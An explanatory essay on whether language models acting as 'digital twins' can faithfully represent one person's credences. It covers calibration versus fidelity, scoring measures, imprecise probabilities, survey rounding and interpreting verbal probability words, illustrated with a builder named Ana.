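# Can a language model faithfully represent a specific person's probabilistic beliefs?

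## What would it mean for a model to represent someone's probabilistic beliefs?

People believe things with different degrees of confidence. A commuter may be sure that the trains are running, fairly confident that the 8:15 will come on time, and doubtful about finding a seat. Philosophers call the strength of such a belief a *credence* and write it as a number from 0 to 1. In the terminology of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80% confident that the train will be on time has a credence of 0.8. It is debatable whether anyone's confidence is that exact, but the number lets us measure how much two people's beliefs differ, or how far a description of someone's beliefs is from what that person believes.

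Anyone can now ask a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to estimate another person's credences. Given some record of the person, such as interviews, messages or survey answers, the model can give a number for how likely she thinks it is that house prices will fall next year. Knowing whether that number matches her actual credence is much harder than getting it.

The *principal* is the specific person whose beliefs the model has to represent. *Fidelity* is how closely the model's account matches the principal's credences, whether or not those credences are accurate. Researchers can't observe credences directly, so they mostly work with the *reported probability*, the number a person gives when asked, which may differ from the credence that guides her actions.

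A faithful model of someone's beliefs reproduces their mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. Most Bayesian philosophers and statisticians hold that these two numbers should add up to 1. This agent will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false, and so loses $5 whatever happens. A model that changed the credences to 0.7 and 0.3 would describe a more sensible person than the one it was meant to represent.

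### How a model comes to stand in for one person

Researchers use the term *digital twin* for a language model that has detailed information about one real person and instructions to answer as that person. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) distinguish twins from "persona bots", which get only a few facts, such as age, gender and party, and represent a segment of the population. Researchers can combine many twins to represent a group, but they cannot recover individual members from a group persona.

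The simplest way to make a twin is to put the person's record into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), every prompt begins "You are the Digital Twin of a specific human" and ends with the participant's own answers, which the model is told to treat "as behavioral evidence, not as a script to copy". Kinzinger and Hartmann describe twins built from two-hour interviews, about 6,500 words per person, and others built from surveys of more than 500 questions. A second way is retrieval, where a program searches the record for the parts relevant to the question and shows the model those. The system in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) identifies what an answer to each new question might depend on, then searches the respondent's earlier answers for evidence about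 it. A third way is fine-tuning, which changes the model's internal parameters by training it further on examples.

Retrieval is limited by its search, and fine-tuning needs far more data than most individuals have left behind and can overfit to their quirks, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Perhaps for that reason, the large fine-tuning projects that Kinzinger and Hartmann review train on data from thousands of people at once; one used 10 million choices by more than 60,000 participants. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude already offer a milder form of conditioning through memory, which carries information about a user from one session to the next, according to *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026).

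In every case, the principal's record is small compared with the text the model has already learned from. That text covers how the world works and what people tend to think, and the model can use its knowledge of either to give a plausible probability without using that record.

### The truth, the typical view and the principal's view

Suppose Ana runs a building firm, and her credence that a given job will finish late is 20%. Builders' records show that 40% of such jobs finish late. Other builders of her age and experience typically put the chance at 30%. A model with Ana's emails in its prompt must answer the question "How likely does Ana think it is that this job will finish late?"

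Ana's view is 0.2. If the model answers 0.3, it has given the typical view of people like her, and if it answers 0.4, it has given the most accurate probability for building jobs. A model that answers 0.4 forecasts better than one that answers 0.2, but it represents Ana less faithfully, and learning more about the building trade would not change that.

The error is visible in this example because the three numbers differ. But on most questions most people hold something close to the typical view, and on many questions the typical view is close to the truth, so a model can estimate the wrong number for a long time and still look faithful. The error becomes visible on questions where the principal disagrees with her peers or is wrong.

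Models asked what a person believes sometimes answer with what is true instead. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten models statements of the form "I believe that X" and then asked "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes. When X was false, the models were right only 48% of the time, averaged over "believe" and three similar expressions, because many of them checked the claim instead of reporting the belief. Nguyen and Salim call this task confusion. Adding an instruction not to fact-check raised the figure to 81%, so most of the failure came from answering the wrong question rather than being unable to answer the right one. They tested only models with downloadable weights, and the leading commercial systems may behave differently. Even so, the test was very easy because the prompt stated the person's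 belief, whereas a model representing Ana has to infer hers.

Models have usable forecasts of their own. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used many different responses to infer the probability a model was in effect working with, then checked how much of that a single direct question could recover. For the best models, the one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance. So a capable model asked "How likely is this job to finish late?" will report its own estimate quite well. This is useful for forecasting, but it also means the model's estimate is always available and could be mistaken for Ana's.

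A model's drift toward the typical view is harder to detect, because its answers still sound human. In *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) distinguishes fidelity to a target person from generic human-likeness, and notes that a wholly fictional character can pass a test of human-likeness. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) tested for fidelity by having models read particular Facebook users' posts and then fill in a personality questionnaire as those users. They compared the answers with two baselines, one drawn from how the population usually scores and the other from the same model's answers without any posts. The second baseline is useful because a model's default picture of a person may not match the population average. A model that cannot beat both baselines has not shown that it learned anything from the person, and the models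 they tested, all fairly old by now, did not consistently beat both.

### Two senses of "calibrated credences"

The word "calibrated" can be confusing here because people use it for two different relations. In the ordinary sense, it relates a person's probabilities to the world. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) describes a weather forecaster who gives many days a 30% chance of rain. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of those days, and likewise for every other probability he gives. Ana is badly calibrated about late jobs because jobs that she gives a 0.2 probability of being late are late 40% of the time.

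A promise to build a model with "the user's calibrated credences" could mean that the model's probabilities match how often things turn out true, or that they match the user's own. The model can't do both if the user is miscalibrated. If Ana is badly calibrated about building jobs, for example, a perfectly faithful model of her will be just as badly calibrated about them. Below, *calibration* always means the match between stated probabilities and how often things turn out true, and *fidelity* means the match with the person.

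*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes three ways a weather forecast can be good: it can match the forecaster's actual judgment (consistency), match the weather that follows (quality), or help someone make a decision (value). For a human forecaster, consistency is mostly a matter of honesty, but a twin has to match someone else's judgment, which it can get wrong without any dishonesty.

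Dawid also points out that a forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day is well calibrated but nearly useless. A model could pass a test of fidelity in the same way if the test only compared averages. If Ana's credences across a hundred assorted questions average 0.35, a model that answers 0.35 to every question matches her average but doesn't distinguish the things she expects from the things she doubts. So a measure of fidelity has to compare the model with the person question by question.

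### Measuring the gap

For a single yes-or-no question, the obvious measure is the *absolute error*, the size of the difference between the model's estimate m and the principal's credence c.

absolute error = |m − c|

If the estimate is 0.4 and the person's credence is 0.2, the error is 0.2. Researchers average this error over many questions or people, and sometimes rescale it. Kinzinger and Hartmann score a twin at 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the largest possible miss. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the human answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. Scores like this make twins look more accurate than they are. A twin that answered 4 to every question would never score below 0.5, because 4 is at most three steps from any answer.

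The baseline a model is compared with matters as much as the model's error. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho et al., 2026) tests how well models predict the survey answers of American households. It uses a *no-change baseline*, which repeats whatever the household reported last time. If Ana said 0.25 last month and says 0.2 now, the baseline is off by 0.05. A model that answers 0.3 is off by 0.1, which may seem small but is twice the baseline's error.

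Many beliefs are spread over more than two outcomes. A household might put probability 0.5 on inflation below 2%, 0.3 on inflation between 2% and 4%, and 0.2 on anything higher. Here Huang and colleagues use the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences over all the outcomes k:

total variation distance = ½ Σ |m_k − c_k|

If the model's figures are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The distance is half their sum, or 0.2. It is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when they have no overlap. For a yes-or-no question, it equals the absolute error. The distance does not depend on the order of the outcomes, so shifting probability from "below 2%" to "2% to 4%" counts the same as shifting it to the top range.

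Studies of groups use the same formula to measure something different. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes the distance as the fraction of predicted answers that would have to be switched to another option for the totals to match the real survey. The distribution here shows how people are divided among the answers. If 20% of builders are certain that a job will be late and 80% are certain that it won't, the group's distribution is 0.2 and 0.8. Those numbers match Ana's credence, but no builder in the group shares her view. A model can therefore have a total variation distance of zero for the group and be wrong about everyone in it.

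The *Brier score* measures something else again. It takes the squared gap between a stated probability p and the outcome o, coded 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not, and averages it over n cases:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p_i − o_i)²

Lower is better. If Ana says 0.2 and the job is late, her score on that job is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64; if it is on time, she scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. Over ten jobs of which four run late, that averages out to 0.28. (Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, summed over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so the original scores run from 0 to 2 and are double these.) The three possible answers to the question about Ana come out like this:

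| Model's answer | What it matches | Absolute error against Ana | Brier score over ten jobs, four late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Ana's own view | 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.3 | The typical builder's view | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | How often jobs finish late | 0.2 | 0.24 |

The two rankings are exactly reversed. The Brier score doesn't take Ana's beliefs into account, so it can't measure fidelity, and anyone who chooses between the twins by Brier score will choose the one furthest from her beliefs. Brier worried that a badly chosen scoring system would lead human forecasters to forecast "something other than what" they think will occur. His score solves that problem for people making their own forecasts, but the problem returns for a twin, which can score better by departing from what the person believes.

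### Who wants the number, and what an error costs

Survey researchers are the largest group so far. Surveys are slow and expensive, and some respondents, such as senior managers, are hard to reach. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that simile.ai, a company selling synthetic respondents, raised $100 million in February 2026. *Digital Twins* (2025), from Columbia University's DAPLab research group, presents twins as a scalable alternative to research on human subjects, but reports that they struggle with precise individual prediction. Economists such as Huang and colleagues want to simulate how households would respond to stimulus checks or changes in unemployment insurance. If real households put their chance of losing a job at 0.2 and the model substitutes a more accurate 0.4, the simulated households will save more than real ones would, and the simulation will get the policy's effects wrong.

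Other people want an agent to act for them. Brunet describes a "delegate", a partial copy of a person, limited to one task and a fixed lifespan. If a delegate has the wrong credence, the resulting loss is easy to calculate. By a simple rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person with credence 0.2 in a claim can accept paying up to $20 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true. If Ana's delegate is offered a contract for $35 that pays $100 if the job is late, and it uses a credence of 0.4, it will buy the contract because it values it at $40. Ana's own credence is 0.2, so she values the contract at $20 and expects to lose $15. On the actual frequencies, the purchase makes her $5 on average. Some principals would be delighted with that, but they ought to know before they hand over the money that they are getting advice or a guardian rather than a delegate.

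A model that corrects a forecaster's probabilities can also harm the forecaster and the people who rely on her in a less obvious way, because they may already be correcting for her errors. Dawid mentions a common suggestion for using a badly calibrated forecaster, which is to learn how she errs and adjust her probabilities accordingly. Suppose a client who has dealt with Ana for years knows that her "20%" means about 40% and plans accordingly. If Ana's twin answers the client's email with the corrected 40%, the client will assume that the number comes from Ana and adjust it upward again.

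## Do people have exact probabilities that a model could get right?

We stipulated that Ana's credence was 0.2. A real builder who says "about 20%" might just as easily have said 15% or 25%, and on some questions she may never have thought about the chances at all. If she has no exact number in mind, a model can't match it to two decimal places, and an answer that is off by 0.05 may not be wrong. So it matters what a credence is. Philosophers have tried to define a person's credences by the bets she would make, and by whatever best makes sense of everything she says and does.

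### Credence as a betting price

Ana's credence that her job will finish late is 0.2, so a ticket that pays $100 if it does is worth $20 to her. She would buy it for $15 and turn it down at $25. The betting account, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, derives her credence by taking the price at which she is indifferent to buying the ticket and dividing it by $100.

De Finetti's version discourages bluffing because Ana names the price and somebody else then decides whether she buys or sells at it. Only $20, which is what she thinks the ticket is worth, protects her in both cases. If she says $30, the other person can make her buy the ticket for $10 more than she thinks it is worth, and if she says $10, he can make her sell it for $10 less.

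This gives a model something definite to get right or wrong, but the price depends on more than belief. Suppose late jobs bring penalties that leave Ana short of cash, so a dollar matters twice as much to her when a job runs late. With the same credence of 0.2, she will now pay about $33 for the ticket, because a 20% chance of gaining $67, with each dollar counting double, roughly balances an 80% chance of losing $33. The ticket works as insurance for her, so a model that inferred her credence from the price alone would put it at 0.33.

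Offering someone a bet can also affect the outcome being bet on. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013) point out in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* that a person's credence in a claim can differ from her credence that the claim would be true if she bet on it. Ana runs the site, so holding a ticket that pays if the job is late would give her a reason to let it slip, and she will take that into account when deciding how much to pay for the ticket.

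People who never gamble have no betting prices, but they still have doubts. Even for people who do gamble, defining credence by betting means giving up an explanation that most of us want to keep. Ana turned down the ticket at $25 because she thought a late finish unlikely. If her credence is just her pattern of accepting and refusing bets, it can't explain why she refused this one. Some philosophers conclude that nobody should try to define degrees of belief in other terms. For digital twins, we only need the more modest conclusion that a bet is good evidence of a credence and should be weighed with what the person wants and fears.

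### Credence as the best reading of a person

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines an interpreter who knows everything about a man named Karl as a physical system, including his whole history and every movement and sound he makes. From these facts alone, taken together, the interpreter has to work out what Karl means and what he believes and desires, and to what degree.

Lewis draws six principles from common sense about people to limit what the interpreter may ascribe to Karl. The principle of rationalization is that the ascribed beliefs and desires should make whatever Karl does the option with the highest expected value. The principle of charity is that the interpreter should ascribe to Karl the beliefs that the interpreter thinks he ought to have. The other four mostly concern language. For instance, the sentences Karl could be brought to say should normally express things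 he strongly believes, unless he has a reason to deceive or keep a secret. On this view, often called interpretivism, Karl's credences are those assigned by the interpretation that fits best overall.

Lewis used his interpreter to dramatize the question of how the physical facts settle the mental ones, not to offer a practical method. But a language model with a folder of Ana's interviews and emails faces the real-life version of the interpreter's task, with a minute fraction of the facts. Even if it interprets the folder as well as anyone could, it can be wrong about her, because the interpretation that best fits forty emails may not be the one that best fits all the facts.

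Interpretivism also implies that the principal's own report doesn't settle what their credence is. The method Lewis prefers starts by treating speech like any other behavior to be explained. Suppose Ana says "20%" but always leaves three weeks free after each deadline, and has no other use for the gap. The interpretation that best fits everything she does might give her a credence of 0.4, and a model that answered 0.4 would then be closer to the credence that guides her than her own report is. Because this argument could be used to excuse any model whose answer differs from its principal's report, it should count only when there is specific behavior to support it.

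In the crude form of charity, the interpreter ascribes his own beliefs to Karl wherever nothing rules them out. A model that did this would fill every gap in Ana's record with its own forecast, again substituting the truth for her view. Lewis prefers a version that takes account of Karl's evidence. The interpreter looks for a common way of reasoning that would lead from his own evidence to his own beliefs and from Karl's evidence to Karl's. He should even ascribe to Karl "those errors which we think we would have made" in Karl's place. If Ana learned the trade under a foreman whose crews nearly always finished on time, this version gives her something like 0.2, whatever the industry records she has never seen show. This is a demanding standard for a language model, because it has to reason without using most of what it learned in training.

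Lewis thought the best fit might not always pick out one number. Where no assignment satisfies every principle, several compromises may be equally good, and he gives the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. He refused to believe that two different assignments could both fit perfectly, but he called this a credo and offered no proof. For real people, the relevant case is compromise. If Ana talks as if her probability were 0.2 but plans as if it were 0.4, there may be no fact that makes 0.27 right and 0.31 wrong, though 0.9 would still be wrong.

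### "Between 30% and 60%"

Now a client asks Ana to build a straw-bale house. She has never built one and knows nobody who has. When asked how likely she is to finish late, she says "somewhere between 30% and 60%", and she won't narrow the range when pressed.

Many philosophers would take her at her word and say that she has an *imprecise credence*, which they represent as a range or, more exactly, as a set of probability functions. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, illustrates the appeal of this view before attacking it. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems silly. James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, holds that a spread of probabilities is the proper response to such unspecific evidence. On his view, even a cleverer and more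 diligent Ana would have a range if she had the same evidence.

Elga's argument against this uses two bets. With the stakes changed to suit Ana's range, they look like this:

| | Job is late | Job is on time | Expected gain at 0.3 | Expected gain at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$10 | +$4 | −$2 |
| Bet B | +$12 | −$8 | −$2 | +$4 |
| Both bets | +$2 | +$2 | +$2 | +$2 |

Ana knows about both bets in advance. She is offered Bet A and then immediately Bet B, and her opinion of the job doesn't change in between. Part of her range favors each bet and part opposes it, so it seems she may accept or decline either one. But then she may decline both and give up a certain $2. Nobody with an exact credence would do that, because anyone below 0.5 wants Bet A and anyone above 0.4 wants Bet B. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational agent has exact credences.

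Defenders of ranges need a rule that stops Ana from refusing both bets, and Elga considers three. First, she could bet according to the midpoint of her range, 0.45. But then she must value a $100 ticket at exactly $45, which is strange if her evidence is too thin to fix an exact credence. Second, refusing Bet A could shrink her range to the part where refusing makes sense, between 0.5 and 0.6. But that would change her opinion of the job when she has learned nothing about it. Third, refusing Bet A could commit her to a plan to accept Bet B. Elga replies that if she cares only about money, Bet B offers her the same thing whether or not Bet A came first, so refusing Bet A can't make it irrational to refuse Bet B.

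Philosophers have not settled whether people have exact probabilities. Moss (2014), in *Credal Dilemmas*, argues that choices spread over time are evidence for imprecise credences, once we look properly at our intuitions about those choices. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that Elga did not establish his case for sharp probabilities.

We can model Ana's beliefs without first settling this debate. Elga's conclusion is about perfectly rational agents, and he says his argument doesn't count against theories of how less than ideal agents should act on their ranges. If he is right, Ana's range is a flaw in her beliefs, like the credences of 0.75 and 0.30 that added up to more than 1, and a faithful model has to include it.

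The bets do show that an agent acting for Ana needs a rule for betting, which she can choose, as well as an account of her beliefs. An agent that bets at the midpoint will take both bets and collect her $2, which she would presumably like. But the rule is not a belief of hers, and an agent that told her client "Ana thinks it's 45%" would be making that up.

### What people say when a survey asks

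Economists have asked large numbers of ordinary people percent-chance questions, and the answers cluster at round numbers. *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (Manski and Molinari, 2010) found strong evidence of rounding in the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. Researchers had usually treated such answers as exact.

Rounding does less harm if the researcher knows how a given person rounds. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, infer this from the person's other answers, separately for each topic and each part of the scale. They then replace the single number with the range of beliefs it could stand for. If all of someone's answers about her health are multiples of ten, for example, her "20%" might stand for anything from 15% to 25%, and a twin that answered 17% would have made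 no detectable error. If she also gives answers like 3% and 22%, her "20%" can be taken more literally.

Answers of 50% cause a different problem. When surveys asked people about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, suspiciously many answered 50%. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, found that this spike disappeared when people chose from a scale with explicit response options instead of supplying their own number. They concluded that some people had been using "fifty-fifty" to mean they had no idea. The same people could therefore seem to hold quite different beliefs depending on the response format.

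In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 respondents to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then to say whether each figure was a good estimate or whether they didn't know. Respondents said they didn't know more often for answers of 50% than for other answers. The "don't know" figures also correlated more weakly with age, diseases and visits to specialists, as one would expect if they expressed little belief. So a twin that reproduces a principal's "50%" exactly can still misrepresent her if it treats the number as a belief that the two outcomes are equally likely.

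Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, added follow-up questions to the Health and Retirement Study in 2016. After people gave their percent chance of developing dementia late in life, the survey asked whether the number was exact or rounded. Those who had rounded could then give either an exact figure or a range. Nearly half of the respondents had imprecise probabilities of dementia, and similar fractions did for entering a nursing home or buying long-term care insurance. Far fewer people were imprecise about care when asked to suppose that they knew whether they would develop dementia. Much of their vagueness about nursing homes therefore came from vagueness about dementia, which suggests that a model of such a person should store the two beliefs together.

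In the published version of the dementia study (2022), people who rounded or gave ranges tended to overstate small probabilities and understate large ones in their first answers, compared with their follow-up answers. If the follow-up answers are the true ones, as the study assumes, then scoring a model against first answers rewards it for giving probabilities too close to 50%. The assumption is reasonable but not certain, since a probing question may also lead people to form an opinion on the spot.

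Ordinary surveys don't record people's ranges because they don't ask for them, but people seem to find ranges easy to give. In *Capturing richer information*, participants answered by drawing an ellipse whose width showed their range, and rated the method 4.18 out of 5 for ease of use.

Incoherent answers are harder to repair. Suppose someone puts her chance of being alive in ten years at 60% and her chance of having died by then at 50%. The second answer implies a 50% chance of survival, which contradicts the first. She never said she was unsure between the two, and each answer may have felt exact when she gave it, so they don't form a range in Ana's sense. A twin given only the first question could match her answer and then give a coherent 40% to the second, where she said 50%. A record of her beliefs should therefore keep both answers and the questions that produced them.

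### Paying people to be honest

People may also shade their answers deliberately, or not try very hard. The standard remedy is to pay them by a *proper scoring rule*, one under which a person expects to do best by reporting what she really believes. The Brier score is such a rule. If Ana's credence is c and she reports r, her expected penalty is

c(1 − r)² + (1 − c)r² = c(1 − c) + (r − c)²

She can't change the first term on the right. The second is zero when r = c and grows as her report moves away from her belief in either direction, so she minimizes the penalty by reporting honestly.

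The same formula shows how weak the incentive is. Suppose Ana receives $100 minus $100 times her penalty. With a credence of 0.2, she expects $84 if she says 20% and $83 if she says 30%. The extra dollar may not be worth the effort of working out which is more accurate. If she dislikes risk, she also has a reason to report a number closer to 50%, even though the rule is designed to reward honesty. Saying 20% pays her $96 if the job is on time but only $36 if it is late, while saying 30% pays $91 or $51, and saying 50% pays $75 either way. In theory, experimenters can correct for risk aversion by paying in chances to win a fixed prize, but the difference between a good answer and a nearly good one remains just as small.

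The squared term also shows how much rounding adds to the expected penalty. If Ana's credence is 0.23 and she says 20%, her expected penalty rises by only 0.0009. Close to 0 or 1, though, the score is a poor guide to how much precision matters. Rounding 1% down to 0% adds only 0.0001 to the expected penalty, but someone who thinks a wall has a 1% chance of collapsing will insure against it, unlike someone who thinks the chance is zero.

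Researchers can't rely on payment to get people to report their ranges honestly. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) draws on a theorem that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities. So no way of scoring Ana's "30% to 60%" against what happens to the straw-bale house can guarantee that her honest range is her single best report. Researchers can still ask her for her range and probe her answer.

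### A number, a range or a blank

A faithful representation of a person's beliefs therefore needs more than one kind of entry. If the person has a number and uses it, the entry should record that number and how coarsely she rounds. If she has a range, the entry should record both ends. It should also record whose range it is, because "30% to 60%" could mean that Ana is undecided or that she has a definite view the model doesn't know because she has never written it down.

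Keeping both ends of Ana's range matters when she learns something new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* sets out the standard rule, which updates each probability in a person's set separately. Suppose Ana hears that the straw supplier has missed a delivery, and she thinks this news is twice as likely if the job will be late as if it will be on time. The bottom of her range rises from 30% to 46% and the top from 60% to 75%. A model that had stored only the midpoint would move from 45% to 62%, and nothing in its estimate would show that she was still unsure.

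For some questions, the model needs a blank to record that the person has not formed a view. The widest possible range, from 0% to 100%, is a bad substitute because of the updating rule. If the set contains every probability between 0 and 1, it will still contain all of them after the news from the supplier, or any other news short of proof. The model would describe someone who can never learn anything about the matter, but a person who hasn't thought about a question can usually form an opinion within a minute of being asked. Entering 50% is worse, because an agent acting on it would pay up to $50 of Ana's money for a $100 ticket on a question she has never considered.

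## Can a model turn a person's words and tone of voice into the right number?

Ana rarely uses percentages in her emails. When a client asks whether the extension will be finished by June, she writes that it's likely, or that she's doubtful, or that it should be fine. A model that represents her has to turn those words into a probability. This should be the easiest part of its job, because she has at least said what she thinks. On most questions, it has to infer a view she never expressed.

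### What people mean by "likely"

On average, people take "likely" to mean about 70% and "unlikely" to mean 30% or less, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change officially defines "likely" as 66% to 100%, and NATO defines it as 60% to 90%. But readers often ignore such guidelines, as Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) point out in *Verbal probabilities*.

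Interpretations of the same word vary widely. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how the public reads medical language. The average reading of "common" ranged from 34% in one study to 71% in another. "Rare" averaged 10% overall, while the European Commission's rules for drug labels reserve it for side effects that occur in 0.01% to 0.1% of cases.

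Professionals also disagree about what "likely" means. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that when 19 avalanche forecasters were asked what the word meant on the danger scale they use, 10 gave 50% or less. One thought it meant that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. An answer that low can be reasonable, because even 10% may count as high for an avalanche.

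The probability that a word like "possible" conveys depends partly on what the person is talking about. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which people took the same word to mean a higher probability when the event was common or serious. For example, they judged "possible" deafness more probable than "possible" insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally prevalent.

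A model could still learn what Ana means if she uses her words consistently. Several reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* found that individuals do use such words consistently, though people differ widely from one another. Other studies dispute this, partly because context can affect what a person means. If Ana's "likely" means 80% for paperwork and 40% for structural problems, no single number for the word will be right for both.

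### From a word to an estimate

A careful reader of Ana's email would apply Bayes' rule. For each credence she might have, the reader would multiply how probable it was before she wrote by how often someone with that credence would choose that word.

P(credence c, given word w) ∝ P(w, given c) × P(c)

Suppose Ana's credence in finishing by June is 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and the reader thinks these equally probable before opening the email. Suppose also that people in general say "likely" 30% of the time when their credence is 0.5, 60% when it is 0.7, and 20% when it is 0.9, because at 0.9 they tend to say "very likely" or "almost certain". Ana is more cautious than most people, and mostly says "likely" when she is nearly sure.

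| Credence | How often people say "likely" | Probability after reading the word | How often Ana says "likely" | Probability after reading the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.7 | 0.64 |
| Estimate | | 0.68 | | 0.81 |

Each set of rates happens to add up to 1.1, so dividing a rate by 1.1 gives the probability beside it. The estimate is the average of the three credences, weighted by those probabilities. A reader who knows only how people in general use the word would estimate 0.68, and one who knows Ana would estimate 0.81. A model that understood ordinary English perfectly but did not know Ana would therefore put her credence 0.13 too low, on average, when she wrote "likely".

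Even the better estimate leaves the reader with a 9% chance that her credence is only 0.5.

### Learning one person's vocabulary

People quickly learn how a particular speaker uses words like "probably" and "might". In *I know what you're probably going to say*, Schuster and Degen showed participants videos of an adult talking to a child who wanted a gumball of a particular color. In the critical clips, 60% of the gumballs in the machine were that color. A "confident" speaker told the child "You'll probably get a blue one", and a "cautious" speaker said "You might get a blue one". After 20 clips, participants expected the two speakers to keep describing the same odds differently.

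Schuster and Degen ran the experiment again to check whether listeners had merely learned that one speaker liked the word "probably". This time they used 25 clips, in which each speaker used "might" and "probably" equally often, and the expectations still differed. The results best fitted an account in which listeners learn both the range of chances each word covers for a speaker and which words the speaker prefers to avoid.

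When turning a person's words into a number, it helps to know both what probabilities she attaches to different phrases and which phrases she is willing to use. For example, two builders might both think "probably" starts at 75% and "almost certainly" at 95%. If the first says "probably", she most likely means something between 75% and 95%, because above that she would have said "almost certainly". The second never says "almost certainly", so her "probably" could mean anything from 75% to 100%.

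The participants could see the gumballs, so every clip paired a word with a known chance. That gave them a great advantage over a model with a folder of emails. Ana's record will have few such pairs, perhaps an occasional "likely, say 80%", though forecasters who write a rationale next to their probability produce them all the time. The obvious remedy is to show Ana a couple of dozen of her old sentences and ask what number she would have put on each, though she may not remember exactly what she thought.

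How often the things Ana calls "likely" happen is the wrong basis for choosing the number that represents her "likely". If she means 80% and is right 60% of the time, this method would give a number near 60%, which corrects her overconfidence instead of reporting her belief. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) do something similar for language models' own hedges. They find the number for each phrase that best predicts whether the answers containing it are correct, which is a good way to decide how far to trust a hedge.

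Some phrases are too rare to estimate separately, so Duan and colleagues pull the estimates for rare phrases toward those for phrases with similar meanings. This part of the method would carry over to a single person. If Ana has written "faint chance" only once, a model could estimate what she means by it partly from how she uses "unlikely".

### How well models read the words

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) ran the first full test of whether models can infer someone else's degree of belief from their words. They first asked 94 people in the United States to read sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and rate how probable the speaker thought the statement was, from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. The sentences combined 14 expressions of uncertainty with 60 statements that no reader could check,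 such as that somebody's boss has two pets.

Ten models then read the same kind of sentence. Each answer was scored by the percentage of people who had chosen the same number for that expression. The highest possible average was 27.6, which would require always giving the most popular number. Google's Gemini scored 25.4 and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 24.4, while individual people averaged 17.6. Seven of the ten models did significantly better than the people. The two weakest, both small models, scored 11.1 and 8.1.

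People scored lower than those seven models because people disagree with one another and the measure favors typical answers, so the scores don't show that the models understand speakers better. Someone who reads "likely" as 85% because everyone in her family uses it that way loses points. The models' answers also varied much less than people's, which helps on this measure but would hurt in a simulation of a varied population.

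Another limit is that Sonia doesn't exist, so she has no credence to compare the answers with. The experiment shows that models read probability words much as an average reader does, which corresponds to the 0.68 in the example of Ana's email, but it can't measure how often the average reader is wrong about the speaker.

### How the model's own belief gets in

The second half of the experiment used 60 statements that readers could check, taken from easy trivia questions. Half were true, such as "The capital city of Peru is Lima", and half were false. The task was still to judge how probable the speaker thought each statement was, so if a speaker believes it is "probable" that the capital is some other city, the answer should still be the probability that "probable" conveys.

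People's scores fell by 0.9 points on these statements, and the models' fell by 4.3 on average. The six best models gave numbers 7 points lower, on average, when the statement was false, and the gap reached 49.5 points for the word "possible". Belem and colleagues repeated the comparison with 400 statements from school science questions, and nine of the ten models again gave different numbers for true and false statements, with gaps of roughly 6 to 17 points.

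Bayes' rule shows one way a model's own opinion can affect its estimate of Ana's credence. P(c), the starting probability of each credence, is supposed to describe Ana. Suppose a model instead bases it on its own opinion that the extension will not be finished by June, and gives credences of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If it assumes Ana uses "likely" as the general population does, it estimates her credence at 0.62. A model that expects the job to finish on time, and reverses those starting probabilities, gets 0.75 from the same word.

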